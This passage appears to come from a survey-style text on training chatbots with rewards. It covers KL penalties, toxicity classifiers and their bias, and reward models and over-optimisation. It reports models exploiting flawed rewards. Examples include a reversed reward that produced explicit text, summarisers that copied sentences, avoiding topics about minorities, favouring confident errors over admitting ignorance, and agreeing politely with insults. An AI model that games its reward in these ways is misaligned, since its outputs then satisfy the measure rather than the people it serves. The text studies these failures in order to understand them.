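To find out which rewards were useful, the researchers trained chatbots on one reward at a time, using Ψ-learning with the KL penalty. The table gives total ratings. The 2019 chatbots started from the stronger baseline, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

| Only reward | 2020 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 15.48 | – |
| Words shared with the user | 14.60 | – |
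| Users' votes | 14.53 | 13.00 |
| User's sentiment | 14.40 | 15.40 |
| User's laughter | 14.28 | 12.98 |
| Asking questions | 14.05 | 14.71 |
| Similarity in meaning | 12.85 | 12.43 |
| Sentiment of the reply | 12.05 | – |
| Words typed by the user | – | 13.70 |
| Conversation length | – | 13.57 |
| Untrained chatbot | 16.03 | 18.59 |

Each total has a 95% confidence interval of about two points either way, so most of the differences within a column could be due to chance. Training to avoid repetition did best in 2020, but its total is too close to the untrained chatbot's to tell them apart. This fits the researchers' explanation for the fall in ratings.

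In the 2020 study, rewarding the chatbot's own cheerfulness gave the lowest total, more than two points below the total for rewarding the user's. That gap isn't conclusive on its own, but Shin and colleagues had already seen the same order when they compared rewarding the reply's own sentiment with rewarding the user's predicted sentiment.

Jaques and colleagues concluded that users' reactions were a better training signal than their votes. The 2019 results offer some support, since the chatbot trained on user sentiment scored 2.40 points higher than the one trained on votes. Training on laughter, another reaction, did no better than training on votes. In 2020, the chatbot trained on votes had a slightly higher total rating than those trained on sentiment or laughter. Jaques and colleagues instead cite the quality rating, where sentiment scored 2.60 and votes 2.53, a difference far smaller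 than the margin of error.

Their practical argument, that every user message has a sentiment score while few replies have a vote, is stronger. Users were told to vote but seldom did, and the chatbot trained on votes didn't receive more upvotes than the others. With so few votes, the experiment can't show whether votes would be the better signal if there were more of them. Laughter was also rare, which may be why training on it gave no clear advantage.

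Training a chatbot to elicit a reaction didn't always produce more of that reaction. In 2019, the chatbot trained to elicit positive messages succeeded with new users, but the one trained to elicit long messages did not. It became very polite instead. The chatbot trained on laughter became the most supportive and cheerful. The researchers thought they had too little recorded data to teach a chatbot how to draw long messages from people.

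### Politeness in exchange for ratings

Jaques and colleagues argued that the method could be worth using even though ratings fell. A developer may need a chatbot to be appropriate, positive and polite, and may accept that some users find its conversation worse. That tradeoff is reasonable for the therapy chatbots that Saleh and colleagues had in mind.

The studies provide better evidence of the drawbacks than of the benefits. The researchers noticed after training that the chatbots had become more polite, and then wrote lists of phrases to measure the change. "Thanks" and "I'm sorry" count as polite, "you're right" and "that's a good idea" as supportive, and "happy" and "great" as cheerful. Counting these phrases can confirm a shift in vocabulary, but not whether the words suited the situation. A chatbot that apologised in every reply would score high on politeness, and one that called every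 plan a good idea would score high on supportiveness. The final reward also had no toxicity penalty, so it did not directly discourage abuse.

It's also unclear whether making a chatbot polite has to lower its ratings this much. Saleh and colleagues found no clear drop in ratings when they penalised toxicity, and their chatbot could generate as many new conversations as it needed through self-play. Much of the drop in Jaques and colleagues' studies may come from training on a small, fixed set of recorded conversations.

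### What became of the KL penalty

Jaques had used a similar penalty in 2017, with rewards based on music theory. The dialogue work brought it to the attention of researchers at OpenAI, who were training language models on people's judgements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, cite both earlier uses and subtract the penalty from the reward for a text $y$ written in response to $x$:

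$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

This is the same objective with $\beta$ in place of $c$. In one task, the researchers asked people to choose the most positive of several story continuations. People judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes diverged from the original model by very different amounts, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target.

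The penalty soon became standard for training language models on human preferences. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that its main benefit is keeping the model's output varied, rather than protecting against faulty rewards. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if its lead is tiny. In the example with two replies, a reward of 0.01 instead of 4 would be enough to raise the second reply's probability to 1. This would happen even with a perfect reward, and a chatbot that always gave the single best reply would be repetitive. With the penalty, the original model acts as a starting belief about what to write, and the reward acts as evidence that updates it.

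Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to reinforcement learning, uses the formula for the best policy to train a model directly on people's choices between replies. As *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this removes the need to train a separate reward model.

More recently, some developers have dropped the penalty when training models to solve problems step by step. *DAPO* (2025) omits it on the grounds that such a model can move far from its starting point during training, so it need not be held close. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a different reason, that a program can check the final answer. The policy needs to stay near its starting point when a learned reward model scores it, because that model is reliable only for text similar to what it was trained on, but a check on a mathematical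 answer stays reliable however far the policy moves.

Removing the penalty can still harm a model. In *APO*'s (2025) experiments, a model trained without it learned reasoning tasks faster at first, then got worse as it forgot earlier knowledge, and it scored lower on general tests. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for long training runs but periodically replaces the original reference model with a newer one, so the policy can keep changing. No program can check whether a reply was kind or a conversation enjoyable, so chatbots trained for those qualities still need some way to stay within the range where their rewards are reliable.

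## Toxicity classifiers as rewards for large language models, from 2020

The toxicity penalty of 2019, which cut swearing by more than two thirds, was one small part of the reward for a small chatbot. From 2020 researchers worked with larger language models trained on vast amounts of web text, and some made the toxicity score almost the whole reward. The scores improved greatly, and in one study human raters also noticed less rudeness. But the classifiers labelled harmless mentions of minorities as abuse and failed to flag replies that politely agreed with an abusive user. A model could also earn a good score by avoiding certain subjects.

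### From crowd labels to a probability

The best-known toxicity classifier of these years was Perspective, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, ran as an online service for publishers and platforms. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) explain in *RealToxicityPrompts* that the classifier was a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites.

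Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, built a similar classifier from 1,804,874 online comments that Jigsaw had published with labels:

1. Several people read each comment, and its toxicity value is the fraction of them who called it toxic.
2. Comments with a value of at least 0.5 count as toxic (144,334 of them), and those with a value of exactly 0 count as non-toxic (1,264,764).
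3. A language model called BERT, with an extra output layer, learns to predict the label from the text. Its output is a probability.

The second step leaves out about 396,000 comments that some raters, but fewer than half, considered toxic. The classifier therefore learns its main task from clearer cases, but a policy in training may well produce borderline ones.

Jigsaw also calibrated Perspective, adjusting its raw scores so that about 70% of texts with a score of 0.7 would be toxic. A higher score means that a text is more likely to be toxic, not that it is nastier. A reward based on the score therefore penalises an obvious insult more than a veiled one, even if the veiled one is more vicious.

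Comments differ from text written by a language model. Three of the researchers behind *RealToxicityPrompts* judged 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts. The correlation between their judgements and Perspective's scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts.

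### Measuring the worst of 25 attempts

Gehman and colleagues wanted to know how easily a language model slips into abuse. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, choosing 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model continues the first half 25 times, with up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. Two measures summarise the results:

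- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

These are the results for prompts that were not toxic themselves:

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
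| GPT-2 with a list of banned words | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 with further training on non-toxic text | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 steered by a classifier as it writes (PPLM) | 0.32 | 0.17 |

A toxicity probability of 0.48 sounds as if half of GPT-2's output were toxic, but it describes the worst of many attempts. If each continuation had the same chance $q$ of being toxic, the probability of at least one in 25 would be

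$$1 - (1 - q)^{25}.$$

This equals 0.48 when $q$ is only 2.6%. The true average is higher because some prompts are riskier than others, but most continuations were still harmless. PPLM was so slow that the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt, and having fewer attempts makes its figures look better than they should.

Banning swear words barely helped, so researchers looked for ways to change the model itself, among them reinforcement learning.

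### One round of training

Faal and colleagues used their classifier to train a small version of GPT-2 by proximal policy optimisation. Each round has six steps:

1. The policy continues a batch of prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.
2. The classifier scores each continuation, giving a positive number if it appears non-toxic and a negative number if it appears toxic.
3. The program subtracts the KL penalty, $\beta \log(\pi/p)$.
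4. The policy writes a second continuation, this time always taking the most probable token. Its reward is the baseline.
5. The program updates the policy according to how far the first continuation beat the baseline or fell short of it.
6. The program adjusts $\beta$ to keep the policy's divergence from the original model near a target of 18.

Suppose a continuation has a classifier score of 2.0, and the policy is about 400 times as likely to write it as the original model was. The natural logarithm of 400 is about 6, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the reward is $2.0 - 0.6 = 1.4$. If the baseline continuation's reward is 1.1, the first continuation's reward is 0.3 higher, so training makes it more probable.

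The adjustment in the last step is deliberately slow:

$$\beta_{new} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{KL}{18} - 1,\ -0.1,\ 0.1\right)$$

The clip function keeps $e$ between −0.1 and 0.1. If the divergence reached 27, which is 50% above the target, $\beta$ would rise by only 1%, from 0.1 to 0.101.

After training, Perspective's scores fell to a fraction of their earlier level. The researchers drew 20 continuations for each prompt.

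| Prompts and measure | GPT-2 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity | 0.642 | 0.174 |
| Toxic prompts, toxicity probability | 0.700 | 0.040 |
| Non-toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity | 0.357 | 0.118 |
| Non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability | 0.234 | 0.005 |

Perspective gives a fairer evaluation here than the classifier that supplied the reward, but both were trained on labelled online comments and probably make some of the same mistakes.

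To check fluency, the researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 80 means the text was about as hard to predict as a choice among 80 equally likely tokens. Perplexity stayed within 10% of the original model's on prompts about gender and ethnicity, but rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion. No one rated the text, so the study can't show whether readers would have found it less toxic or any good.

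Without the KL penalty, the model's text became incoherent. Given the prompt "Two Asian girls are talking about", it wrote a few words of news prose and then "cour cour cour". The toxicity reward did not discourage such text because it contains no insults.

### Learning from labelled attempts

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used Perspective itself as the reward for a larger version of GPT-2. They avoided some of the difficulty of proximal policy optimisation by turning the problem back into imitation:

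1. The model continues each prompt, and Perspective scores the results.
2. The program sorts all the continuations collected so far by score and divides them into five equal groups.
3. It puts a label at the start of each example to show which group it came from.
4. The model learns to reproduce every example given its label, with a KL penalty to keep it near the original model.
5. In the next round the model writes with the label of the least toxic group, which supplies new and usually better examples.

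The model still sees toxic examples, but it learns to connect them with a label that no one will use later. Lu and colleagues compared the method with proximal policy optimisation on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. They measured diversity as the number of different two-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
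|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 |

The same classifier provided both the reward and the test this time, so the human ratings are important. Raters comparing pairs of continuations found Quark's less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%, and saw no difference in the rest. So many ties are unsurprising because most of GPT-2's continuations were harmless to begin with. The raters also preferred Quark's for fluency (26% to 19%) and for relevance to the prompt (22% to 14%). They saw no overall difference in toxicity between Quark and proximal policy optimisation, rating each less toxic in 12% of pairs, although Quark had scored slightly better on Perspective.

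The same method, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, raised the share of positive continuations to neutral prompts from 50% to 95%. Raters found the text more positive than GPT-2's in 58% of pairs and less positive in 4%, and again found it more relevant. Lee and colleagues had seen coherence fall by over a third when they rewarded sentiment on English tweets. The better result here may be due to a starting model trained on far more text, and to training that kept the new model close to the starting one.

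These are some of the clearest cases in which people agreed that a classifier-based reward had improved a model's text. But the models were continuing sentences from web pages, and none of the raters had a conversation with them. A chatbot also has to respond to what someone else has said.

### Mistaking identity for abuse

A classifier can misjudge a text, and Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) that such mistakes matter more as training succeeds. Working with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, they removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data, discarded toxic output, and steered the model with PPLM. Together these methods, which didn't include reinforcement learning, cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01.

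The researchers then had at least three raters judge each sampled continuation. On average, the methods that lowered Perspective's scores also lowered the raters' toxicity judgements. But among continuations that still scored above 0.75, raters considered far fewer toxic than expected from their scores, and after the strongest interventions most of these high scores were false alarms.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones, and that training removes only toxic texts.

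| Out of 10,000 texts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 500 | 20 |
| Toxic and flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Harmless but flagged | 95 | 100 |
| Share of flagged texts that are toxic | 83% | 15% |

The classifier is as accurate as before, but most of the text it flags is now harmless. If training continues, the policy can improve its score mainly by avoiding that harmless text.

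False alarms are also more common in text that mentions particular groups. When Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data most strictly, 30.2% of the model's continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". This is partly because abusive comments often target minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the names of those groups with abuse.

The labels are another source of error. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers trained on common collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. Labellers often don't know the dialect and misread it.

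The DeepMind researchers had their models continue tweets in African-American English and in what linguists call White-aligned English. For the unfiltered model, Perspective gave a toxicity probability of 0.72 for the first dialect and 0.59 for the second, but human raters gave the continuations almost equal average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. Human judgement isn't a perfect standard either, since the raters' agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

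Better labels are one proposed remedy. People were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was in African-American English. This supports changing the instructions to raters, but Sap and colleagues did not train a language model on a classifier built from the resulting labels.

Faal and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by changing the classifier's training. Besides toxicity, their classifier also predicted the type of abuse and whether a comment mentioned a gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. They wanted it to learn to distinguish mentioning a group from attacking it. The extra tasks raised the share of toxic comments it caught from 71% to 90%, and the share of flagged comments that were toxic from 83% to 89%.

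The classifier improved overall, but those figures don't show whether it raised fewer false alarms about minorities. The researchers also didn't train a second policy on the plain classifier for comparison. The trained policy's toxicity probability on prompts about African Americans fell from 0.447 to 0.018, but a policy could achieve the same drop by changing the subject.

### Agreeing politely with an insult

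Even a classifier that scored single sentences perfectly would miss harm that depends on the conversation. If a user insults an ethnic group and the chatbot answers "I know, right?", the reply contains nothing offensive by itself. A classifier that scores only the reply would reward it, and might even give it a higher score than "That's a hateful thing to say", which contains a hostile word.

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, studied how often people and chatbots agree with offensive comments. They collected 2,000 Reddit discussions, added replies from two language models, GPT-3 and a chatbot called DialoGPT, and asked crowdworkers which comments were offensive and which agreed with earlier ones. Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of safe ones, perhaps because users who disagree with an offensive comment tend not to reply. Both models had learned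 this pattern and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

The researchers then tested chatbots on 250 discussions that ended with an offensive comment. The chatbots included Blender, a Facebook chatbot that had received extra training on polite conversations, and a version of DialoGPT that the researchers had trained further on replies that were both inoffensive and neutral. Two people judged each reply, and a third settled disagreements.

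| Chatbot | Offensive replies | Replies that agree | Replies that disagree | Plausible replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 65.2% |
| Blender | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 91.2% |
| DialoGPT trained on inoffensive, neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 77.2% |

Blender was offensive about half as often as DialoGPT but agreed with offensive comments slightly more often. The difference in agreement could be chance, and part of it may reflect Blender's greater coherence, since an incoherent reply can't agree with anything. Still, polite training clearly didn't stop Blender from agreeing with offensive comments. None of these chatbots was trained with a toxicity reward, but such a reward would have the same weakness if it ignored the user's message.

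Counting swear words would also miss most of DialoGPT's offensive replies. Only 3.35% of them contained profanity, compared with 66.47% of Reddit users' offensive replies, because DialoGPT's developers had removed discussions containing offensive phrases from its training data.

The proposed remedy is a classifier that takes the conversation as input. Baheti and colleagues compared BERT, which was given one comment at a time, with a classifier built on DialoGPT, which was given the whole discussion up to that point. The scores are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

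| Comments to classify | BERT, one comment | DialoGPT, whole discussion |
|---|---|---|
| First comment in a discussion | 0.598 | 0.737 |
| Later replies | 0.610 | 0.674 |

The second classifier was better at both, but its advantage was larger on first comments, which had no earlier conversation to read. Much of the gain must therefore have come from something other than reading the conversation, most likely DialoGPT's earlier training on Reddit discussions.

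Detecting agreement was harder still, with the best classifier reaching an F1 of only 0.385. The classifiers were also less reliable on text written by chatbots, which is almost all they would have to judge if used as a reward. A version with extra training data scored 0.714 for offensiveness across all comments, but 0.489 on DialoGPT's replies. The researchers acknowledged that their classifiers also seemed to generalise poorly to Blender, whose replies were not in the training data.

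Context-aware classification is sensible, but these classifiers were too inaccurate to reward a policy safely. Agreement fell from 21.2% to 17.2% in the human judgements after training on neutral replies, but that drop is also within the margin of error. A chatbot that stays neutral, never agreeing or disagreeing, can't object to abuse.

### Avoiding the subject

A policy can also respond to a flawed reward by avoiding whatever tends to lower that reward. Suppose that when a user mentions being gay, the original model stays on the subject 80% of the time and changes it 20% of the time. Both kinds of reply are harmless, but the classifier gives the first an average toxicity score of 0.30 and the second 0.05. The reward is 1 minus the toxicity score, so changing the subject gets 0.25 more reward on average.

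Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of changing the subject rise by a factor of $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, and the probability of staying on the subject drops from 0.80 to 0.25. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it drops only to 0.71. But the stronger penalty also leaves more real abuse in place. If the original model wrote a toxic reply (with a score of 0.90) 20% of the time and a harmless one otherwise, the weaker penalty would almost eliminate the toxic reply, while the stronger one would leave it at about 4%.

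Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found this kind of avoidance with four other methods: further training on non-toxic text, discarding toxic output, and two ways of steering the model as it writes. They gave GPT-2 the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in African-American English and 50 in White-aligned English, and asked crowdworkers to compare its continuations before and after detoxification. Every method made GPT-2 more likely to drift off topic when the tweet was in African-American English.

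Stronger intervention widened the gap. The original model was already worse at predicting African-American English, with perplexity about three times as high as on White-aligned English. As the researchers strengthened GeDi, one of the steering methods, the ratio rose to almost 400. They also cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

There is less direct evidence for reinforcement learning. In *Quark*'s experiments, training only on the least toxic fifth of the examples gave the best toxicity score but the worst writing. The toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.014, while perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and diversity fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The researchers suspected that the model had overfitted to a few safe texts.

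Training on all five groups prevented this, and the KL penalty helped Faal and colleagues avoid gibberish. *Quark* depended less on the penalty, and removing it changed toxicity and diversity very little, probably because the model was still imitating whole examples, good and bad. But perplexity and diversity mostly measure whether text is fluent and varied, so a policy can score well on both without ever mentioning Islam.

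To look for lost subjects, Welbl and colleagues measured how well each model still predicted text about different groups. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering the training data made it worse on the women. They warned, however, that this test can miss severe avoidance. If a filter on the model's output keeps every possible text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, it can raise the average loss (the negative log-probability per token) by no more than

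$$\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n},$$

where $n$ is the length of the text. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01 and 200 tokens, the limit is 0.023, or about 1% of the model's usual loss of 2.4. A filter could make texts about women up to 100 times rarer and the measure would barely move. Asking people whether replies stay on the subject, as Xu and colleagues did, is a more direct check.

### Written rules and the end of Perspective

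Another proposed remedy is to write rules and have a language model check each reply against them. A rule such as "don't endorse an insult to a group" covers polite agreement with such insults, which single-sentence classifiers miss, and another could require the chatbot to discuss a user's religion or sexuality normally. The model can use the whole conversation, and developers can change a rule without collecting new labels.

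There is some evidence that language models can recognise toxicity. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were consistently better at it than their base versions. This result concerns detection, so it is only weak evidence of what would happen if a policy trained against such a judge for thousands of updates. The judge can also inherit biases from its training, and it may detect toxicity less well if its developers have removed abuse from its training data. When Welbl and colleagues filtered their data strictly, the F1 score of a toxicity classifier built on the resulting model fell by 0.05 points.

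Recent work on toxicity often changes the model's internal workings or its output without using a reward. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the attention heads (parts of a Transformer that combine information from different words) that cause toxic text, and intervene on them. They report up to 5.34% more toxicity reduction than the methods they compared it with. *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (2025) combines a model's output with that of a smaller one trained to avoid toxic language. It still tests on *RealToxicityPrompts*, using the 1,199 prompts most likely to draw toxic output.

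Perspective will soon be unavailable for scoring such tests. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will run until December 31, 2026, and that the company stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February. Jigsaw's stated reason is that AI has advanced and fewer people need a separate tool for this purpose. The company won't help users move to a replacement, though it notes that Perspective has inspired other tools.

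After the closure, researchers won't be able to repeat *Quark*'s training with the original reward or compare a new model's Perspective scores with older ones. Exact comparison was already difficult because Google could update the classifier at any time. Lu and colleagues noted that their scores came from the version online between January and May 2022. By then, many chatbot developers had moved to preference models for harmlessness, which learn from people's choices between whole replies.

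## Learned reward models and the measurement of over-optimisation, from 2019

Reward models trained on people's choices began to replace hand-written scores in 2019. In several experiments people clearly preferred the results, which had rarely happened with hand-written scores. But a policy can exploit a learned reward too, and beyond a certain point more training makes its replies worse. A reward model that matches people's choices more closely doesn't fully solve this, because people sometimes choose a reply that agrees with them over one that is correct.

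### Turning choices into scores

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number for a whole reply. To train it, developers show people two replies to the same message and record which one they choose. If the model gives the replies scores of $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that a person will choose A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

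Training minimises the pairwise loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected})}}$$

Suppose reply A scores 1.5 and reply B scores 0.5. The model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap nearly three times as strongly. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to all of them would not change the prediction or the loss.

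In the earlier example of a user who had a bad day, the developer had to decide how much weight to give cheerfulness relative to asking a question. When people compare replies, they make that judgement each time they choose one. A reward model that is given the whole conversation can learn that cheerfulness suits good news and grates after bad news, which a sentiment classifier given only the reply can't do. But the comparisons don't record why people chose a reply, so if people often choose longer replies because they contain more information, the model may learn to reward length instead.

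Ziegler and colleagues first asked raters to score texts from 1 to 10. Raters used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the policy changed. The researchers then asked them to pick the best of four texts instead, which also made better use of the time spent reading the prompt. Their loss function extends the formula above to four options.

### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues compared a learned reward with a sentiment classifier in their task of continuing book extracts in a positive way. One version of GPT-2 used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as its reward, and another used a reward model trained on 5,000 human choices. Judges preferred the second version's continuations to the first's for 77% of the extracts, and to the original model's for 88%.

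The instructions asked people to consider the characters' and narrator's moods as well as the events. A classifier trained on product reviews had little chance to learn about these, so some of the advantage may come from more suitable training material. The judges also worked for the same labelling company as the people who supplied the training choices. The researchers warned that such a test shows that the model fits these people's judgements, but not that the judgements capture what matters.

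The choices were noisy, as two labellers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, when chance would give 25%. Yet 20,000 choices produced no clear improvement over 5,000.

A coding error showed how much the reward model had learned. The error reversed the reward but left in place the incentive to write natural language. The instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so during training, while the researchers were asleep, the policy soon came to write only fluent, sexually explicit text.

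Their other experiment, on summaries, had a less obvious problem. After training on 60,000 of the labellers' choices, the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts, but they liked a program that always copied the first three sentences even better.

Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers found no unsupported claims in 29 of 30 news summaries, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained by imitation. But copying is also easy to check for, and the researchers suspected that labellers had used it as a shortcut. If so, the reward model had accurately learned preferences that were a poor measure of a summary's quality.

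### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) applied the method to conversation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other they tried to elicit harmful replies, such as toxic language or a plan for a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

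The researchers kept the helpfulness and harmlessness data separate because the two goals conflict. A good plan for a robbery, for example, helps the user who asked for it but is harmful. A model could avoid harm by refusing every request, but it would then be useless. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on both learned to reward help with ordinary requests and polite refusal of harmful ones.

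Crowdworkers found the chatbot trained on both sets very helpful and much less harmful than the one trained on helpfulness alone. They preferred its replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but the researchers cautioned against reading much into this figure because the test may not represent real tasks.

Each conversation continued from the chosen reply, so choosing the worse reply made the harmlessness conversations keep deteriorating, and the data contained few examples of a chatbot handling hostility well. Bai and colleagues thought this made it harder to train a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have people choose the better reply.

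Developers can also use separate reward models for different qualities. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, a separate reward model for rules. Developers can retrain or replace one model without changing the others, but they must again decide how to combine the scores.

Neither approach fixes mistakes in the choices themselves. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The crowdworkers had instructions not to reward lies, but they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

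The reward model made similar mistakes. Given a question about US presidential elections, it strongly favoured a confident explanation with subtle errors over an admission of not knowing the answer. Li and colleagues had penalised "I don't know" as dull, but here it was the honest reply. The reward model's misjudgement may be partly because people wrote both replies, while it had trained only on text from language models.

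Bai and colleagues tested whether a policy was exploiting its reward model by dividing the comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores roughly matched until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training scored the policy increasingly higher than the other did. This test can't detect errors that both models share, such as any that came from the crowdworkers who supplied both halves of the data.

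### Measuring the peak

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a reward model stand in for people:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human choices, and treated its score as the true one.
2. This "gold" model compared pairs of replies and produced 100,000 artificial choices.
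3. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices.
4. They trained policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not have seen the decline.

Gao and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the original model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

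$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The original model's score is 0. At the peak the slope is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \quad \text{and} \quad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$:

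| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The policy gets most of the benefit early. Moving from a distance of 2 to the peak adds only 0.34 to the score, and by a distance of 12.18 the whole gain is lost. The peak is also very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.3, the peak would be at a KL divergence of about 106, with a score of 3.09. In the experiments, larger reward models had lower values of $\beta$, so a policy could train against them for longer before its true score fell.

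The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays the same but writes $n$ replies and the reward model picks one. Cui and colleagues had done this with 20 candidates and a contradiction classifier. The formulas are

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The peak is now at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the peak is at a distance of 2, or about 147 candidates. Choosing from more candidates would lower the true score, even though the policy itself is not trained. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

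Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance. Training reward models on more comparisons helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The effect of data quantity was less regular than that of model size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues identified no explicit law for it.

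*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices between replies as the true score. Neither study used people to measure the peak, so human judges could place it somewhere quite different.

### Why the true score falls

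Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain the decline. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Then

$$\text{expected true score} = \text{proxy score} \times \frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

If the true score has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, two thirds of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true score. The true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

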